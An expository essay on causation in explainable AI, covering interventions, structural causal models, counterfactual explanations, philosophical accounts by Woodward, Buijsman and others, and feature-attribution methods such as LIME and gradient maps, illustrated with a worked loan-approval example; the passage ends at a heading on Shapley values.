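# Causal explanation in explainable AI: attribution, counterfactuals, interventions and mechanisms

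## What is being explained and what it means to keep a causal connection

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of telling people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Doctors, lenders and courts use such models, and often nobody, including the developers, understands why a model produced a given result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's present form to 2016, when the American defence research agency DARPA began a programme of XAI research and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which gave companies a legal reason to explain automated decisions. Researchers have since produced many explanation methods and have long argued about what the methods explain. Much of the argument is about causation. A method may show that an input feature is associated with an output, and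 readers will tend to assume that the feature caused the output, which may be wrong.

### Trained models and their explanations

A trained model is a fixed function together with the program that runs it. Developers start with a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm adjusts them until the formula's outputs fit a large collection of past cases. The parameters then stay fixed, and the program computes an output for each new input. In a model for loan decisions, the input might be an applicant's income, savings and age, each of which is called a feature.

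Some models, such as a decision tree with five branches, are simple enough for anyone to follow. A large neural network may have billions of parameters, and a developer could inspect them all without learning why the network turned an applicant down. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. Afroogh and colleagues stress that opacity is relative to a person. A model that its developers can follow may still baffle a doctor or a borrower.

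Researchers respond to opacity in two broad ways. They can build a readable model from the start, or they can keep an opaque model and run a separate procedure on it after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. LIME, a popular post-hoc procedure, makes many small changes to an input, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to the results. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is the term for how well an explanation matches what the model actually relied on.

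### Four objects of explanation

Suppose a bank's application form has two fields, income and postcode. Half the applicants earn £60,000 and half earn £40,000. The bank's model approves everyone with an income of at least £50,000 and ignores the postcode field. The town has a north and a south postcode. Houses in the north cost more, so income affects where people live, with 80% of the higher earners in the north and 80% of the lower earners in the south. An applicant from the south who earns £40,000 is refused and asks why.

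Her question could be about several things. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, distinguishes three: what in the model caused the output, how the features affect one another in the world, and what the applicant can control. She could also be asking how training produced a model that behaves this way, which is not on Baron's list. "Keeping the causal connection" means something different for each.

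An explanation of the model itself keeps the causal connection if it cites something in the input that, had it been different while the rest of the input stayed the same, would have changed the output. This is close to the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a cause. Income meets this condition, but postcode doesn't, because the clerk can type "north" instead of "south" and the application is still refused. Baron adds that such an explanation is contrastive, meaning that it explains why the model gave one output rather than another, and that it comes in degrees. A person may know one of the causes or all of them. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know all of them, since a partial list might leave out the applicant's race.

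The causal relations among features in the world are a separate matter. For example, income affects where people in the town live. An explanation keeps this connection if a real change in income would cause the change it describes in where people live. Nobody could check this by inspecting the bank's model, because the model contains nothing about house prices.

A loan applicant cares whether an action open to her would change the decision after all the action's effects have occurred. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, considers an applicant who learns that she would have received the loan with a higher level of education. Getting a degree takes years and also changes salary, so she will be older and have a different income when she returns to the bank. Advice that assumes education can change while everything else stays the same may therefore fail.

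Finally, we can ask why training produced a threshold of £50,000. An explanation here keeps the causal connection if different training data, or a different training procedure, would have produced a model that behaves differently in the way described. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain and compare the models, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect instead. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a training example's influence as the expected difference between a behaviour of the altered model and the same behaviour of the actual one. To calculate it, researchers must first choose the behaviour, the change to the example (such as deleting it or giving it extra weight) and the process that leads from the change to a new model.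 Li, Zhao and colleagues tested these choices on a small classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute accurate reference answers. Deleting examples ranked them differently from reweighting them, and changing the process from a single training step to full local re-optimisation gave almost unrelated rankings. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that chance can also make two training runs on the same data end in different models. They propose asking how the data affect the whole spread of models that training might produce.

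An explanation can succeed with one of these objects and fail with another. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) mentions image classifiers that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians use when they take X-rays. "The model predicted disease because of the token" may be correct about the model, even though the token doesn't cause disease. Baron's own example is Sara, a borrower who was refused but would have been approved if she had earned more, saved more or been older. Her age is a cause of the output, but she can't change it except by waiting. In the town with two postcodes, "people in the north earn more because only they can afford to live there" is true of the world but doesn't explain the model's computation.

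### Correlation, confounders and the do-operator

Two events are correlated if they occur together more often, or less often, than they would if they were independent. Among the bank's applicants, half live in the north and half receive approval. If location and approval were independent, 25% of applicants would be northerners with approved loans, but the actual share is 40%. So 80% of northern applicants receive approval and only 20% of southern ones do, even though the model ignores postcode.

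The correlation comes from income, which affects both where people live and what the model outputs. A common cause that makes two variables vary together, although neither causes the other, is a confounder. A structural causal model makes such an arrangement explicit. It consists of a set of variables and an equation for each that states how its value comes about, plus some background factors that the model leaves unexplained. For the town it has three lines:

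- Income = whatever background factors settle a person's earnings
- Postcode = a function of income and of other background factors, such as family ties
- Output = "approve" if income is at least £50,000, otherwise "refuse"

Each equation has a direction, because it describes how the quantity on the left gets its value from those on the right. The direction matters when someone intervenes on a variable, which means setting its value directly, overriding its usual causes while leaving every other process alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, on which the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match intervenes on the flame, and we represent this by replacing the flame's equation with a fixed value. An intervention affects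 only the variables that depend on the one being set, so the meat cooks according to the new flame while the gas level stays as it was.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention with a "do". P(approved | north) is the chance of approval among applicants who are observed to live in the north, which is 80%. P(approved | do(north)) is the chance of approval if someone moved applicants to the north regardless of their income. To compute it, we replace the postcode equation with "Postcode = north" and leave the other two lines unchanged. Half of the applicants still earn £60,000, so the answer is 50%, as it would be for the south. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives a general method for cases like this one, where the only confounder is known and measured. We find the chance of the outcome within each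 level of the confounder, then average these chances, weighted by how common each level is in the population. Here that is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The recipe requires knowing which way the causal arrows point. Suppose that in a second town the north has better jobs, so people's addresses affect their incomes, but the percentages are the same as before. The bank's records from the two towns would be indistinguishable, however many it collected. Yet in the second town P(approved | do(north)) is 80%, because people who move north get northern wages. An analyst therefore needs an identification assumption, such as "addresses do not affect incomes", which is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out one causal conclusion.

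The model doesn't use postcode in either town, so the clerk who edits only that field gets the same refusal. But moving house is good advice only in the second town.

### Pearl's three kinds of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns what goes with what, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, or what an observer can infer about a loan from a northern postcode. Doing concerns what happens if somebody changes something. A shop's sales records show how customers behaved at past prices, but Pearl argues that we can't tell from these records alone what would happen if the shop doubled its prices tomorrow. Imagining concerns a particular case that has already happened, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache, or whether this applicant would have received the loan if she had lived in the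 north.

To answer a question of the third kind, we infer the background factors from the facts of the case, make the imagined change, and compute the result with the same background factors. The applicant in the first town earns £40,000 for reasons unconnected with her address. If she were moved north, she would still earn £40,000 and the model would still refuse her. The answer for her is therefore a definite no, whereas it was 50% for an applicant picked at random and moved north.

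Pearl holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The two towns showed that observations are not enough to determine the effects of an intervention, and the second town also shows why experiments are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose an experimenter there assigns people to postcodes at random and finds approval rates of 80% in the north and 20% in the south. Of every hundred people in the south, eighty are refused, and the experiment implies only that between sixty and eighty of them would have been approved in the north. If nobody earns less by living in the north, the twenty approved in the south would be approved there too, so sixty of the refused would make up the rest of the northern total. If those twenty would all have been refused in the north, all eighty northern approvals must come from the people refused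 in the south. Narrowing the range would require further knowledge of how addresses affect particular people's incomes.

The same choice of question arises for explanation methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that give each feature a score, distinguishes two kinds of score. The first reflects what happens when one sets a feature to a value, and the second reflects what one should expect on observing that value. For the bank's model, postcode can get a nonzero score only of the second kind.

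### The complaint about counterfactual methods

A review by Chou and colleagues sharpened the debate over causes in XAI. They surveyed algorithms that produce counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have given a different output ("with an income of £50,000 you would have received the loan"). They classified each algorithm by its design and by whether it rested on a formal theory of causation such as Pearl's. They judged that only one did, a method by Karimi and colleagues that recommends actions to people with unfavourable decisions and treats those actions as interventions in a structural causal model. Even that method had to use a partial and imperfect causal model, because the true one is hard to recover from data. Most of the others searched for the nearest input with a different output, using various measures of distance. Chou and colleagues concluded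 that current methods deliver "spurious correlations rather than cause-effect relationships" and so cannot give people a causal understanding of a decision.

Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, observe that "counterfactual" in XAI usually means a small input change that alters a prediction, whereas in Pearl's theory it means what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. A method can find an input change that alters a prediction without any model of the world.

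Still, the review's conclusion is stronger than its evidence. The evidence shows that designers had not tied their algorithms to an account of causes, but not that the algorithms report mere correlations. An algorithm that feeds an altered form to the bank's model and records the new output has intervened on the model's input. If it changes only the postcode, the output stays the same. The criticism is more convincing when the explanation concerns the world or the applicant's options, because a search that alters income and postcode as if they were unrelated will propose combinations that no real action brings about. Baron gives the criticism a narrower, more defensible reading: several designers had borrowed the mathematics of causal models, but nobody had systematically checked whether the resulting explanations pick out causes according to a worked-out definition of a cause.

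Karimi, who led the work on the one method that Chou and colleagues exempted from their complaint about counterfactual methods, extends that complaint to the whole field in a 2026 position paper. He blames XAI's disagreements on its neglect of a target that does exist, the true causal model of the system in question. He sorts the field's questions into six. Two are about data (what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them), two about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work) and two about decisions (why this one, and why it would differ for another input). The pairs correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. His first theorem is that anyone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided there are no causal loops or unmeasured confounders. His second is that anyone whose causal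 model differs from the true one, in an equation or in the distribution of the background factors, will get at least one of the six wrong.

The theorems prove less than the title suggests. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as the one that the true causal model gives, so the first theorem is nearly true by definition. The second explicitly assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is nearly its conclusion. He replies that the theorems set a "normative ideal", like the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody has but everyone can measure progress against. That is a fair use for them, but the second theorem covers the six questions together, and a person with only one question may need much less. To learn why the bank's model refused her, the applicant needs only the third of the three equations, even if she is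 ignorant or wrong about what drives house prices.

Karimi concedes that correlations may suffice for spotting patterns or biases, that the causal grounding an explanation needs depends on what its user wants to do, and that his proposal replaces one hard problem with another, discovering causal structure from data. The difficulty also depends on what is being explained. The true equations governing the world are mostly unknown, and observational data alone may never reveal them. The developers of a trained model already have every equation, since the program consists of them, and they can intervene on any part as often as they like, but they lack a description at a scale that a person can understand.

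## Causation as what changes under intervention

The clerk who edited only the postcode got the same refusal and learned that the bank's model ignores postcode. If she had also corrected the income figure, she would have learned nothing about postcode from a new decision. James Woodward's account of causation depends on this difference between good and bad ways of making a change. He holds that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y, and most of his account explains what counts as the right way.

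### When a change counts as an intervention

The idea that causes are means of changing their effects predates Woodward's account. *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a 1993 version by the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price. They held that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

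Free action is the wrong test for causation. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts storms without affecting them. If someone checks the air pressure and then freely chooses to set the needle to match, the needle still predicts storms, so the free-agent test would count it as a cause. The test would also count a worthless drug as a cause of recovery if a doctor freely chose to give it and patients recovered because the attention did them good.

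Woodward replaces freedom with four causal conditions. A change I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- I alone settles the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the doctor's attention did.
- I does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as the setting of the needle did.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

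The clerk who edits only the postcode meets all four conditions. A clerk who typed "north" only on the forms of applicants she knew to be well paid would not, because their pay would affect both her typing and the model's output.

None of the conditions requires a human agent, so a natural event with the right causal history can be an intervention. A causal claim can also be true even if nobody could ever make the change. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that shifted the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also pull on the oceans directly, in which case it would not be an intervention. Woodward still accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull were different.

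Race is a harder case. Some statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, think that claims about race as a cause are defective or unclear, since we have no definite idea of what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping everything else about her the same. A trained model that takes race as an input avoids part of this difficulty, because the clerk can edit the race field as easily as the postcode. It is therefore clear what it means to say that the entry in that field caused the refusal, even if it is unclear what it means to say that her race did.

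### Direct causes and the choice of variables

Woodward defines a direct cause relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of Y's values) while other interventions hold every remaining variable in the set at some fixed value. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y when the other variables respond as they normally do.

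X can be a direct cause without being a total cause. Suppose each year of further study takes 6 points off an applicant's credit score but also raises her salary by £2,000, and each £1,000 of salary adds 3 points. An extra year of study then leaves her score unchanged, so study is not a total cause of the score. If we hold her salary fixed, each extra year lowers the score by 6 points, so study is a direct cause.

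Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables we list. Income is a direct cause of the bank's decision if the list contains only income, postcode and decision. But the program might first check whether income is at least £50,000, store the answer, and use the stored answer to decide. If we add the stored answer to the list and hold it fixed, changing income no longer changes the decision, so income becomes an indirect cause even though the program is the same. Likewise, a neural network's inputs are direct causes of its output if we list only the inputs and output, but usually indirect ones if we also list the values the network computes in between.

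The definition holds the other inputs "at some fixed value", which need not be their actual value. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who earns at least £50,000 or has a guarantor. If an applicant earns £60,000, removing her guarantor doesn't change the decision. But it does if we set her income to £40,000, so the guarantor field is a direct cause. When Baron uses the definition to test counterfactual explanation methods, he holds the other inputs at their actual values. This test is narrower and suits questions about one applicant.

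### Why the circle is harmless

Woodward's conditions for an intervention all use causal terms, so he cannot reduce causation to something simpler. Menzies and Price had hoped to do that by starting from our experience of bringing about one thing by doing another. Woodward instead explains causal claims by relating them to other causal claims.

We can tell whether a change to X was an intervention without already knowing whether X causes Y. If we couldn't, the definition would be useless. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide which patients get a drug and which get an identical dummy pill. She can know that the coin alone settled who took the drug, and that it has no other effect on recovery, without having any opinion about whether the drug works. She finds that out by comparing the two groups. Pearl's definition is more open to the charge of circularity, because he describes an intervention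 on X as leaving all other mechanisms intact, and these seem to include whatever mechanism connects X to Y.

Woodward's account also conflicts with rival theories, which shows that it is not empty. Some philosophers hold that a continuous physical process must link a cause to its effect by transferring energy or another conserved quantity. On that theory, a gardener's failure to water a plant does not cause its death. Woodward says it does, because an intervention that made the gardener water the plant would have saved it. For the same reason, he can count a blank field on a loan form as the cause of a refusal. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that he lets one mark of causation override all the others. He agrees that he relies on a single mark, but replies that she has produced no uncontroversial case in which relying on it leads to the wrong answer.

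### Dependence without causation

Designers of counterfactual explanation methods often cite a different philosopher, David Lewis. In its simplest form, his theory is that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis tests this by considering the possible worlds in which the first event does not happen and asking whether the second happens in those most similar to ours.

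Baron gives three cases of this kind of dependence without causation. If a diamond's molecules were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard, but its hardness consists in having that lattice. If I had not written "a", I would not have written "party", but writing the "a" is only part of writing the word. If 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than 1 and itself, but numbers do not cause anything.

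Lewis excluded such cases by requiring cause and effect to be separate events, and by specifying in detail what makes one world similar to another. Baron reports a consensus among philosophers that even this restricted dependence does not guarantee causation, which is one reason he prefers Pearl and Woodward's framework. But the "party" example is a problem for Woodward too. If "whether I write the 'a'" and "whether I write 'party'" are treated as two variables, someone who stops my hand after the "p" changes both, and the four conditions do not obviously rule this out. Woodward therefore needs a requirement like Lewis's, that the variables stand for things that could vary separately.

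Explanations of models can violate this requirement. Suppose a lender defines "high risk" as a credit score below 600. An applicant who is told she is high risk because she scored 580 learns what the lender means by the phrase, but not what lowered her score.

The two theories can also disagree about whether a counterfactual is true. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a faulty model approves only requests for exactly £15,000, and an applicant asks for that amount and gets it. Would she have been approved if she had asked for something between £10,000 and £30,000? On Lewis's theory the answer is yes, because no world is more similar to ours than our own, and in our world she asked for an amount in that range and was approved. An interventionist answers no, because the model would have refused every other amount in the range. Anyone who plans to act on an explanation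 needs the interventionist's answer.

### From causes to explanations

For Woodward, naming a cause is not enough to explain an effect. An explanation also needs a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect. To explain why Y has the value y, we give the generalisation together with the actual value of X, and three conditions must hold:

- The generalisation and the stated values are true, or approximately true.
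- According to the generalisation, Y has the value y when an intervention gives X its actual value.
- An intervention could give X some other value for which Y would be different, and the generalisation correctly predicts the new value of Y.

The refused applicant has an explanation in this sense if she knows that the model approves only applicants with incomes of at least £50,000 and that her income is £40,000. She can then answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, the model would still refuse her at an income of £45,000 but would approve her at £55,000.

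Interventions also give explanations a direction, which calculation alone does not. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. We can calculate either length from the other, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. Cutting the pole shortens the shadow, but piling up earth where the shadow falls shortens it without changing the pole's height.

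In 2022 the philosopher Stefan Buijsman applied Woodward's definition to explainable AI and pointed out that a program may reverse the natural causal order. A flagpole's height determines the length of its shadow, but if an algorithm calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow's length is its input and therefore explains its output. Similarly, when a diagnostic model predicts a disease from its symptoms, the symptoms explain the model's output, even though the disease causes the symptoms in the patient.

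Buijsman also used Woodward's definition to argue that a single counterfactual explains little. Suppose a baseball breaks a window, and someone says that the window would have survived if the ball had been slower. This seems to explain the breakage, but only because we fill in a generalisation, that glass breaks when an object hits it above a certain speed. It is also true that the window would have survived if the Earth's mass had been larger by a certain amount, since stronger gravity would have brought the ball down before it reached the window. A listener who doesn't think of gravity will find this second counterfactual baffling.

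Some true counterfactuals about models are baffling. One image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got the same picture right when the shovel was red or blue. "With a red shovel, the model would have been correct" is true, but we still don't know what the model does with yellow. "With a higher income, you would have received the loan" seems clearer because we assume a rule about income and lending. The model may not follow that rule, since its response to income could rise, fall and rise again.

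### What makes an explanation of a model deep

For Buijsman, an explanation of a model's output is a generalisation that matches the model, within a chosen margin of error, on the actual input and on at least one other input for which the model gives a different output. A decision tree that imitates an opaque model will usually qualify. A heat map of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive does not, because it doesn't show how the output depends on those pixels. Buijsman still thinks such maps are useful. If a map shows that a tank classifier is sensitive to the sky, for example, the developers know that something is wrong.

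LORE, which produces rules, comes close to qualifying. In one example, it gives the rule that the model refuses clerks under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and adds that the model would approve an income above 900. But an applicant with an income of 850 cannot tell what to expect, because the rule covers only refusals and no single generalisation connects it to the added statement about approvals.

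Explanations that qualify can be better or worse, and Buijsman measures their depth by abstraction, breadth and accuracy. Abstraction concerns the variables an explanation uses. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. Similarly, "because the picture is mostly yellow" explains the label "banana" better than a list of yellow pixels.

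An explanation can be too abstract. We could say that the pigeon pecked because it met something stimulating, where "stimulating" means red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the brain. This covers even more cases, but most of the list has nothing to do with the card. Buijsman therefore also requires specificity, which excludes variables that combine the relevant factor with irrelevant ones.

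Breadth is the range of cases to which a generalisation applies, and Buijsman counts other models among these cases. His example is a classifier that recognised a fish called the tench by detecting human fingers. Anglers prize tench, so most photographs of the fish show somebody holding it. One generalisation that covers this classifier is that training makes models rely on any irrelevant feature that reliably accompanies the right answer. The same generalisation covers a recruitment model that rejects women for engineering jobs. Accuracy is how closely the generalisation's predictions match the outputs of the models it covers.

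By these measures, printing out the model's complete formula is a poor explanation because, although the formula is perfectly accurate, its variables are as fine-grained as they can be and it applies to only one model. Breadth is the most questionable measure. The generalisation about fingers explains why training produced a model of this kind, but someone who asks why the model labelled her photograph "tench" may want to know only what it responded to in the picture, and other models have no bearing on that. Buijsman replies that the broader generalisation shows how the output would change if the training data changed, which a developer needs to know to repair the model. He leaves open which other models are relevant enough to count.

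### The explanation game

The philosophers David Watson and Luciano Floridi also start from Woodward, but they make the quality of an explanation depend on who receives it. They describe a two-player game in which Alice wants to know why a model gave a certain output, and Bob, who can run the model on any input, tries to help her.

Alice first names the output she expected or wanted instead. If a model classifies a handwritten 1 as a 7, she wants to know why it didn't output 1. "The figure has no closed loops" would explain why it didn't output 8, which doesn't answer her question. She also specifies the terms she wants the explanation in (perhaps curves and edges rather than pixels), the decisions she faces, how likely she thinks various hypotheses are, and how much the possible outcomes matter to her.

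Bob translates the inputs into Alice's terms and fits a simple model, such as a short list of rules, to the opaque model's behaviour, usually giving most weight to inputs similar to the one in question. Alice asks what would happen if things were different until she feels able to answer such questions herself. The players then score the explanation on accuracy (how well Bob's model matches the opaque one), simplicity (how well Alice can now predict the results herself) and relevance (how much it improves the decision she has to make). They play further rounds in different terms, and keep each explanation unless another scores better on one measure and at least as well on the others. Watson and Floridi identify conditions under which the players are almost certain to find the best available set of explanations in a feasible amount of computing time.

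Relevance is their most useful addition. They imagine a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. It refuses a poor Black woman and tells her the reason was her finances. This explanation is simple, and it is accurate because the bank would have approved her if she had been wealthy. An explanation citing her race would be just as simple and accurate, and only that one would show her that she might have grounds to sue. Woodward's definition does not distinguish between the two explanations, but the one citing race scores higher if the score takes into account her decision about whether to sue.

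The game requires Alice to name an alternative output, and Buijsman also thinks that explanations answer questions like "why this rather than that?". Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, agrees that a contrast helps pick out the relevant information. If someone asks why *Adam* ate the apple, we might answer that nobody else was there. If they ask why he ate the *apple*, we might answer that the alternative was pie and he is on a diet. But Räz denies that every explanation needs a contrast. A person can ask why she received a certain prediction without naming an alternative, and he thinks we can answer in full if the model is a short formula with a few variables.

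*Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that Buijsman and *The Explanation Game* set out to answer how an algorithm generates an output, and fall short when the question is why. The chapter connects this failure to two familiar problems about scientific explanation. The first is how to identify the explanatory dependence relations. The second is factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true, to which the chapter considers an alternative.

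The bank's model shows how serious the problem about dependence can be, because a rule based on postcode can meet Buijsman's condition, as he first states it, even though postcode has no effect on the model. One such rule is "approve applicants from the north and refuse applicants from the south". It matches the model on a southerner who earns £40,000, whom the model refuses, and on a northerner who earns £60,000, whom it approves. Buijsman's measure of accuracy would count against the rule, which is wrong about one applicant in five, but would not disqualify it as an explanation. Woodward's own definition excludes the rule, because an intervention on postcode leaves the southerner's refusal in place. To exclude such rules, Buijsman would have to require that a generalisation stay correct when each variable it mentions changes separately.

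Factivity requires an explanation to be true, which is a problem for Bob. His simple model may match the opaque model's outputs for every input near Alice's while computing them differently. He can then correctly tell Alice what the output would be for a similar input, but if she asks what the opaque model relied on, he may be describing only his simple model.

### The argument that models contain no causes

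Both proposals assume that a trained model has causes in it for an explanation to cite. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks often assume the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make "causal-mechanistic" part of their definition of that field's explanations. But Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, now argues against reading any such explanation as strictly causal, and he applies this to the framework behind his own earlier account. His argument has four premises:

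1. Explainable AI aims to explain the behaviour of trained models, as distinct from the behaviour of the particular computers that run them.
2. A trained model is a mathematical function or a piece of software.
3. Mathematical functions and software are both abstract objects.
4. Abstract objects do not stand in causal relations.

It follows that a trained model, strictly speaking, contains no causes.

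Buijsman supports the claim that models are functions by pointing to how textbooks introduce them. Textbooks start with inputs paired with correct outputs and describe a procedure for fitting a function to the pairs. Some explanation methods also work directly on the function, for instance by calculating how steeply the output rises as a pixel gets brighter.

The claim that software is abstract needs more argument, because software has to run on something. Buijsman notes that programmers write a program for any suitable machine and do not equate it with the copy on any one machine. A program also sets a standard of correctness. If a damaged chip makes 2 + 2 come out as 5, we say the computer failed to carry out the program, so we must be treating the program as something other than what the computer did. Buijsman concludes that software is a specification, an abstract object that people create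 for a purpose.

The obvious reply is that every run of a model is a physical process. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are explainable, and they apply several standard accounts of scientific explanation to them, including causal ones. For a network that examines mammograms, they count feeding in the image and carrying out each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between layers as causal interactions, which together lead to the output. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects their claim that the standard accounts apply to deep neural networks just as they would to any natural phenomenon.

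Buijsman accepts that a run is a causal process. He replies that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the function, which would be the same on a different computer, and that describing what happened on one chip would not give them that understanding.

The dispute therefore depends on the first premise, which is true of some requests for explanation and false of others. A developer who asks how the bank's model treats income is asking about the function that every working copy computes. The applicant is asking what caused a particular event, the refusal on a particular day. If a damaged chip had turned an approval into a refusal, the correct explanation would cite the chip, because the function would not account for the refusal.

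A causal explanation of her refusal also doesn't have to describe voltages. Woodward lets us choose our variables, and "the income field contained 40,000" is a very coarse description of a physical state of the bank's computer. Someone could have intervened on that state, and the computer would then have printed a different decision. Similarly, a recipe is an abstract object and causes nothing, but too much baking powder can make a cake collapse. So Erasmus and colleagues are right about individual runs. Buijsman is right that a claim about the model in general goes beyond any run, and that moving between the two requires assuming that the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

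### What survives if the argument is right

Most of Woodward's method still applies on Buijsman's view. A model's output still depends on its input, and the function depends on the training data, in the sense that different inputs or data could have given different results. Counterfactuals in pure mathematics are puzzling because they require us to reason about impossible situations, such as 2 + 2 being 5. Counterfactuals about a model's inputs are much easier. We can find out what the model would output for an income of £55,000 by running it on that income.

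We can still speak of interventions too, if we allow the word where there are no causes. Buijsman replaces "causes" with "depends on" in Woodward's four conditions and finds that changes to a model can meet all of them. We can set an input to any value, regardless of what usually determines it. The change can reach the output only through the function, and we can make sure it is unrelated to any other change in the system. Buijsman concludes that structural equations remain legitimate tools for describing models. The clerk's experiment with the postcode field gives the same result whichever philosopher is right.

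Buijsman might lose the direction of explanation. Causes explain their effects and not the reverse, but equations can be read both ways. Some philosophers try to recover the direction by pointing out that a given input fixes the output, whereas many different inputs could have produced a given output. The philosopher Marc Lange replies that this asymmetry disappears once we describe the situation in enough detail, and Buijsman thinks that machine learning supports Lange's reply. Some algorithms start from the output a person wants and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Once we define "nearest", they can give a single answer, so there are definite counterfactuals from output to input as well.

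Buijsman's solution is to look at the order of computation. A program computes the output from the input, and overwriting the output during a run leaves the input unchanged. He suggests that this order is part of the program's instructions, but also that we can rely on the direction of causation in the machines that run it. The second suggestion weakens his position, because it makes his non-causal account depend on causation where it most needed a substitute. The instructions are a better basis, since they specify which values are used to compute which others, whether or not anyone runs the program.

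Buijsman acknowledges that this solution does not cover every explanation of a model's behaviour. One of his examples is a theorem about fairness. Suppose a lender wants its model to have equal approval rates for two groups overall, for the people in each group who would repay, and for those who would not. In one group 50 people in every 100 would repay, and in the other only 20 would. If the model is right about 90% of those who would repay and 90% of those who would not in both groups, it approves 45 + 5 = 50 people in every 100 in the first group and 18 + 8 = 26 in the second, so the overall approval rates differ. The lender can meet all three demands only in special cases, such as when the two groups repay equally often or when the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. The arithmetic explains why developers keep running into this conflict, and it involves no program,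 no order of steps and no component that anyone could change to remove the conflict.

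## Feature attribution and statistical dependence

Feature attribution methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. They compare the model's actual output with its outputs for altered or incomplete inputs. How a method makes this comparison determines whether its scores describe causes of the output.

### LIME and gradient maps

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain single outputs of any classifier. To explain why a classifier put a message in a certain category, LIME does the following:

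1. List the words in the message.
2. Make many copies of the message, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its similarity to the original, so that close copies count most.
5. Fit a formula to the recorded outputs that uses only a few words and adds a fixed amount for each one present.

The amounts in the formula are the scores. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

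Ribeiro and his co-authors applied LIME to a classifier that sorted messages from Christian and atheist newsgroups with 94% accuracy. For one message, the high-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheist group. LIME deletes words at random, which is an intervention on the input, so it had found words the classifier responded to. But the scores are only as accurate as the simple sum LIME fits to the classifier's outputs, and no such sum will fit if the effect of one word depends heavily on which others are present. The scores also depend on how the input is divided into parts. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to a tint that covers the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express.

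Gradient maps, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for image classifiers, use much smaller changes. They show how steeply the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if one pixel changed very slightly and the others stayed the same. A single backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel, and the pixels with the steepest change appear brightest. These maps are often noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common alternative, Grad-CAM, which applies the same idea to a late layer of the network. Each channel in that layer records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel, adds the channels together weighted by these averages, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heat map.

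A gradient describes a real causal effect, but only of a tiny change. The bank's model refuses an applicant who earns £40,000, and it would still refuse her if she earned a pound more, so the gradient for income is zero even though income alone decides the outcome. Integrated Gradients is meant to fix this. It averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the total change in that feature.

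### Shapley values and missing features

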